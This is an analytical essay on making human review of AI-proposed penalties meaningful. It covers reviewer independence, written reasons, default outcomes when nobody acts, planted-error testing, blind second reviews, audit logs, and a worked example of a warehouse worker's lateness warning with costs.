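The ICO has held since 2019 that reviewers must have the authority to override an AI system and be confident that nobody will penalise them for it, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). Authority alone was not enough for the Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged overrides, or for the Robodebt staff who worked to volume targets.

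Protecting reviewers from punishment may not be enough, because a reviewer who is free to refuse can still approve what she believes her employer wants. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that safeguard. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness even when nobody had told them what those interests were.

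One safeguard is to separate reviewers from the people who benefit from the outcome. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, calls for independent reviewers with a manageable caseload, and for that independence to be written into job descriptions and reporting lines. Reviewers' pay should not depend on how many penalties they approve or how many cases they close. The argument for these measures rests mostly on incentives. The payment formula in Medicare's WISeR programme shows how a company can profit from refusals, but not how much this influences its clinicians.

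### Reasons for agreeing as well as for refusing

Suppose a reviewer must write a reason only when she overrides a proposal, as with the Home Office's IPIC tool, and each reason takes two minutes to write. If she rejects 10 of 80 proposals, she spends 20 minutes writing reasons, enough time to review three more cases.

Requiring reviewers to give a reason whether they accept or reject the AI's proposal would remove the imbalance. At two minutes per reason, however, 80 files would take 160 minutes, a third of the working day, and the time for reading each file would fall from six minutes to four. An agency could ask for only one sentence per reason, or hire more people.

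Requiring reviewers to write down their reasons would most obviously fail if they pasted in the same sentence every time or had a language model write it. Under a more useful rule, reviewers would have to name something in the file that the proposal did not mention and respond to the affected person's own explanation. California's new duty to corroborate a dismissal with other evidence partly does this. There is little evidence that requiring written reasons improves decisions, so for now the case for it rests on argument.

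### What happens if nobody acts

An agency can arrange its process so that no penalty takes effect until a person adopts it, which is the "gate" that Baum and Laux describe. It can also have proposals lapse if nobody adopts them within, say, 60 days, so that people don't face a threatened penalty indefinitely.

The choice between veto and adoption matters most when there are too few reviewers. Suppose a model proposes 400 penalties a day and the agency's only reviewer examines 80. After 20 working days, 6,400 proposals are waiting. If penalties take effect automatically after a short veto period, almost all 6,400 people will soon be penalised without review. If a reviewer must adopt each penalty before it takes effect, nobody will be penalised without review. In that case, if the model is right 90% of the time, the agency will have held up 5,760 justified penalties and spared 640 people a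 wrongful one.

If penalties require a person's approval, an understaffed agency will fail to impose some that are deserved. Someone who thinks this is as bad as penalizing innocent people would prefer automatic penalties. But a default of no penalty places the burden of understaffing on the agency, which can hire reviewers or set the model to propose fewer penalties, rather than on the accused, who can do neither. In Michigan, where a claimant's failure to answer an accusation could lead to a penalty, she could lose money without ever having seen the accusation.

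The default, meaning what happens if the reviewer does nothing, does not ensure that anyone reads the file. Managers with a growing backlog may press the reviewer to sign faster. The default also has to suit the kind of decision. For a benefit someone already receives, doing nothing should mean that payments continue. For a new application or a request for surgery, doing nothing has the same effect as refusing, as patients waiting for answers under WISeR found. In those cases, a fair default might be approval after a deadline. Records from Michigan and WISeR show the harm a bad default can do, but the claim that a better one would improve decisions still rests on argument rather than experiment.

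### Planted errors, blind reviews and logs

Reviewers who rarely see a mistake tend to stop looking for one. Security staff who screen bags by X-ray face the same problem, and the EDPS points to the solution used there, Threat Image Projection. The software inserts images of fictional weapons and other threats at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether she caught them.

A benefits agency could estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting wrong proposals among real ones. If one case in 40 were planted, a reviewer with 80 cases a day would see 20 planted errors in two working weeks. If she caught 16, her catch rate would be 80%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. If she overturned 40 real errors at the 80% rate, she probably missed about ten others.

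This estimate is valid only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. It also does not cover correct proposals that the reviewer rejects. A nervous reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting almost everything, so the agency must have someone re-examine a sample of her rejections. The software must also withdraw each planted case before a letter is sent to a real person. X-ray screening shows that the method can work as a routine, but its value in benefit or disciplinary decisions is untested.

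The ICO suggests a variation called "mystery shopping", in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI system receives deliberately misleading information. This presumably tests whether she maintains a well-founded disagreement or gives way.

A second reviewer can provide a different kind of check. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential arrangement, where the second person sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it, from a parallel one, where neither knows what the other decided. If an agency wants to measure a model's influence, the second reviewer should not see the model's proposal either. Suppose reviewers who saw the proposals imposed penalties in 190 of 200 randomly chosen cases, and blind reviewers would have done so in 160. The difference suggests that the proposals are producing penalties that people would not have chosen themselves. It could also mean that the blind reviewers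 are more lenient, so the agency should assign reviewers to the two roles at random.

Logs are the easiest check to add. The ICO wants organisations to record overrides, the reasons for them and what reviewers considered before making their final decisions. Software can also record the time spent, the documents opened and every change to a draft. Such logs are much better at exposing a lack of review than at proving that one took place. They can show that nobody considered a worker's reply because nobody opened it, but a reviewer can open a file without reading it. An outside audit of Spain's VioGén system found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, a figure that would be easier to interpret with a record of what they had read.

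Agencies also have to act on the results of their checks. If tests show that one reviewer catches hardly any errors, the agency should reopen her earlier cases. The ICO's toolkit includes a process for this. Checking samples cannot replace the original review, because it usually finds mistakes after the harm has occurred and doesn't help people whose cases weren't sampled.

### One lateness case under two workflows

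In an example from the ICO's draft guidance, a clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness, and the HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO considers this meaningful involvement. Whether this review protects the employee depends on what the manager looks at.

Suppose a warehouse worker clocked in after 10:00 on six days in one month. Company rules allow a final warning after four unexcused late arrivals. On four of the six days, her supervisor had agreed by email to a 10:30 start because of medical appointments, so only two of the late arrivals were unexcused. The clock data are accurate, but a model given only those data proposes a final warning.

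| Step | Weak workflow | Strong workflow | Evidence for the strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First view | A finished warning letter | Clock records, rota, emails and the worker's reply | Laboratory |
| First judgement | After reading the letter | Recorded before any proposal appears | Laboratory, with mixed results for forcing functions |
| Explanation | A fluent paragraph on her attitude | Each claim linked to a document | Argument, with some laboratory support |
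| Time | 72 seconds | Time to read the file and speak to her | Laboratory, and field records of extreme haste |
| Refusing | Counts against a target | Carries no penalty | Field records of pressure on reviewers |
| Pay | Bonus for cases closed | Fixed salary | Argument |
| Written reasons | Only for refusing | For either answer | Argument |
| No action | Warning issued after seven days | Proposal lapses | Argument, and field records of harmful defaults |
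| Checks | None after sign-off | Planted errors, blind second reviews and logs | Field practice in X-ray screening, otherwise argument |

In the weak workflow, the manager reads a letter that lists six facts, and nothing in it looks wrong. Refusing it would take longer than signing, and the warning will go out next week whatever she does. In the strong workflow, she reads the emails before she sees the proposal, counts two unexcused late arrivals and records that no warning is due, so she knows why the proposal is wrong when it appears.

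Some official policies allow much of the weak version for routine work. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) says that for many uses of AI, signing off a document or closing a ticket is enough to show human review, and that review logs are optional. Its worked example is a low-risk internal task, and the state requires more for uses flagged as higher-risk. This division is sensible as long as somebody classifies a disciplinary letter as higher-risk. An office that treated the letter as ordinary paperwork would have little record of whether anyone had read the emails.

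### Costs, and how reviewers adapt

For minor penalties, the strong workflow would cost roughly $3.50 more per case than the weak one. Reviewing 400 cases a day at six minutes each takes 40 hours of staff time. Blind second reviews of 5% of cases add two hours, and ten planted cases add one. The total is 43 hours, compared with eight in the weak workflow. At $40 an hour, the difference is $1,400 a day.

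If the weak review catches none of the model's errors and the better review catches half, then at a 5% error rate the better review prevents ten wrongful penalties a day for $140 each. That is cheap if the penalty is a month's benefits. At a 0.5% error rate, each prevented error costs $1,400, which would be hard to justify for a $50 fine that the agency can easily refund.

The more serious objection is that reviewers get used to checks. *AI Watchdog* cites a long-term study by Vance and colleagues (2018) of how people tune out repeated computer security warnings, which combined brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments. Reviewers could also start to ignore a prompt to consider an innocent explanation. They may enter "penalty" as their first judgement in every file just to reach the proposal, or learn that planted cases always have round numbers.

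An agency can vary the prompts and the planted errors, and move people between roles. Laux (2023), as described by the EDPS, proposes fixed terms or rotation for people who oversee automated systems. But staff who feel constantly tested may start rejecting sound proposals in case they contain planted errors.

Some features should hold up better as reviewers get used to the process, because they don't need fresh effort in each case. A proposal that lapses unless the reviewer signs it will still lapse after she has been doing the job for years, and she can't be swayed by a recommendation she isn't given, however tired she is. Prompts and written reasons depend on her taking them seriously every time. This is an inference from how the features work, since the experiments with prompts and flags did not follow people through years of routine cases.

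Green would want evidence before an agency adopts any such workflow, and one early trial wouldn't be enough because reviewers may become habituated. The agency could remove a single feature, such as the early judgement, from a random tenth of its cases and have independent reviewers compare the errors in those cases with the errors in the rest. It should repeat the comparison a year later, when its own reviewers have had time to find shortcuts. Even a workflow that passes these tests can't make every model acceptable. The EDPS holds that organisations should reject some systems outright, such as emotion recognition in hiring, instead of relying on reviewers to contain the harm.
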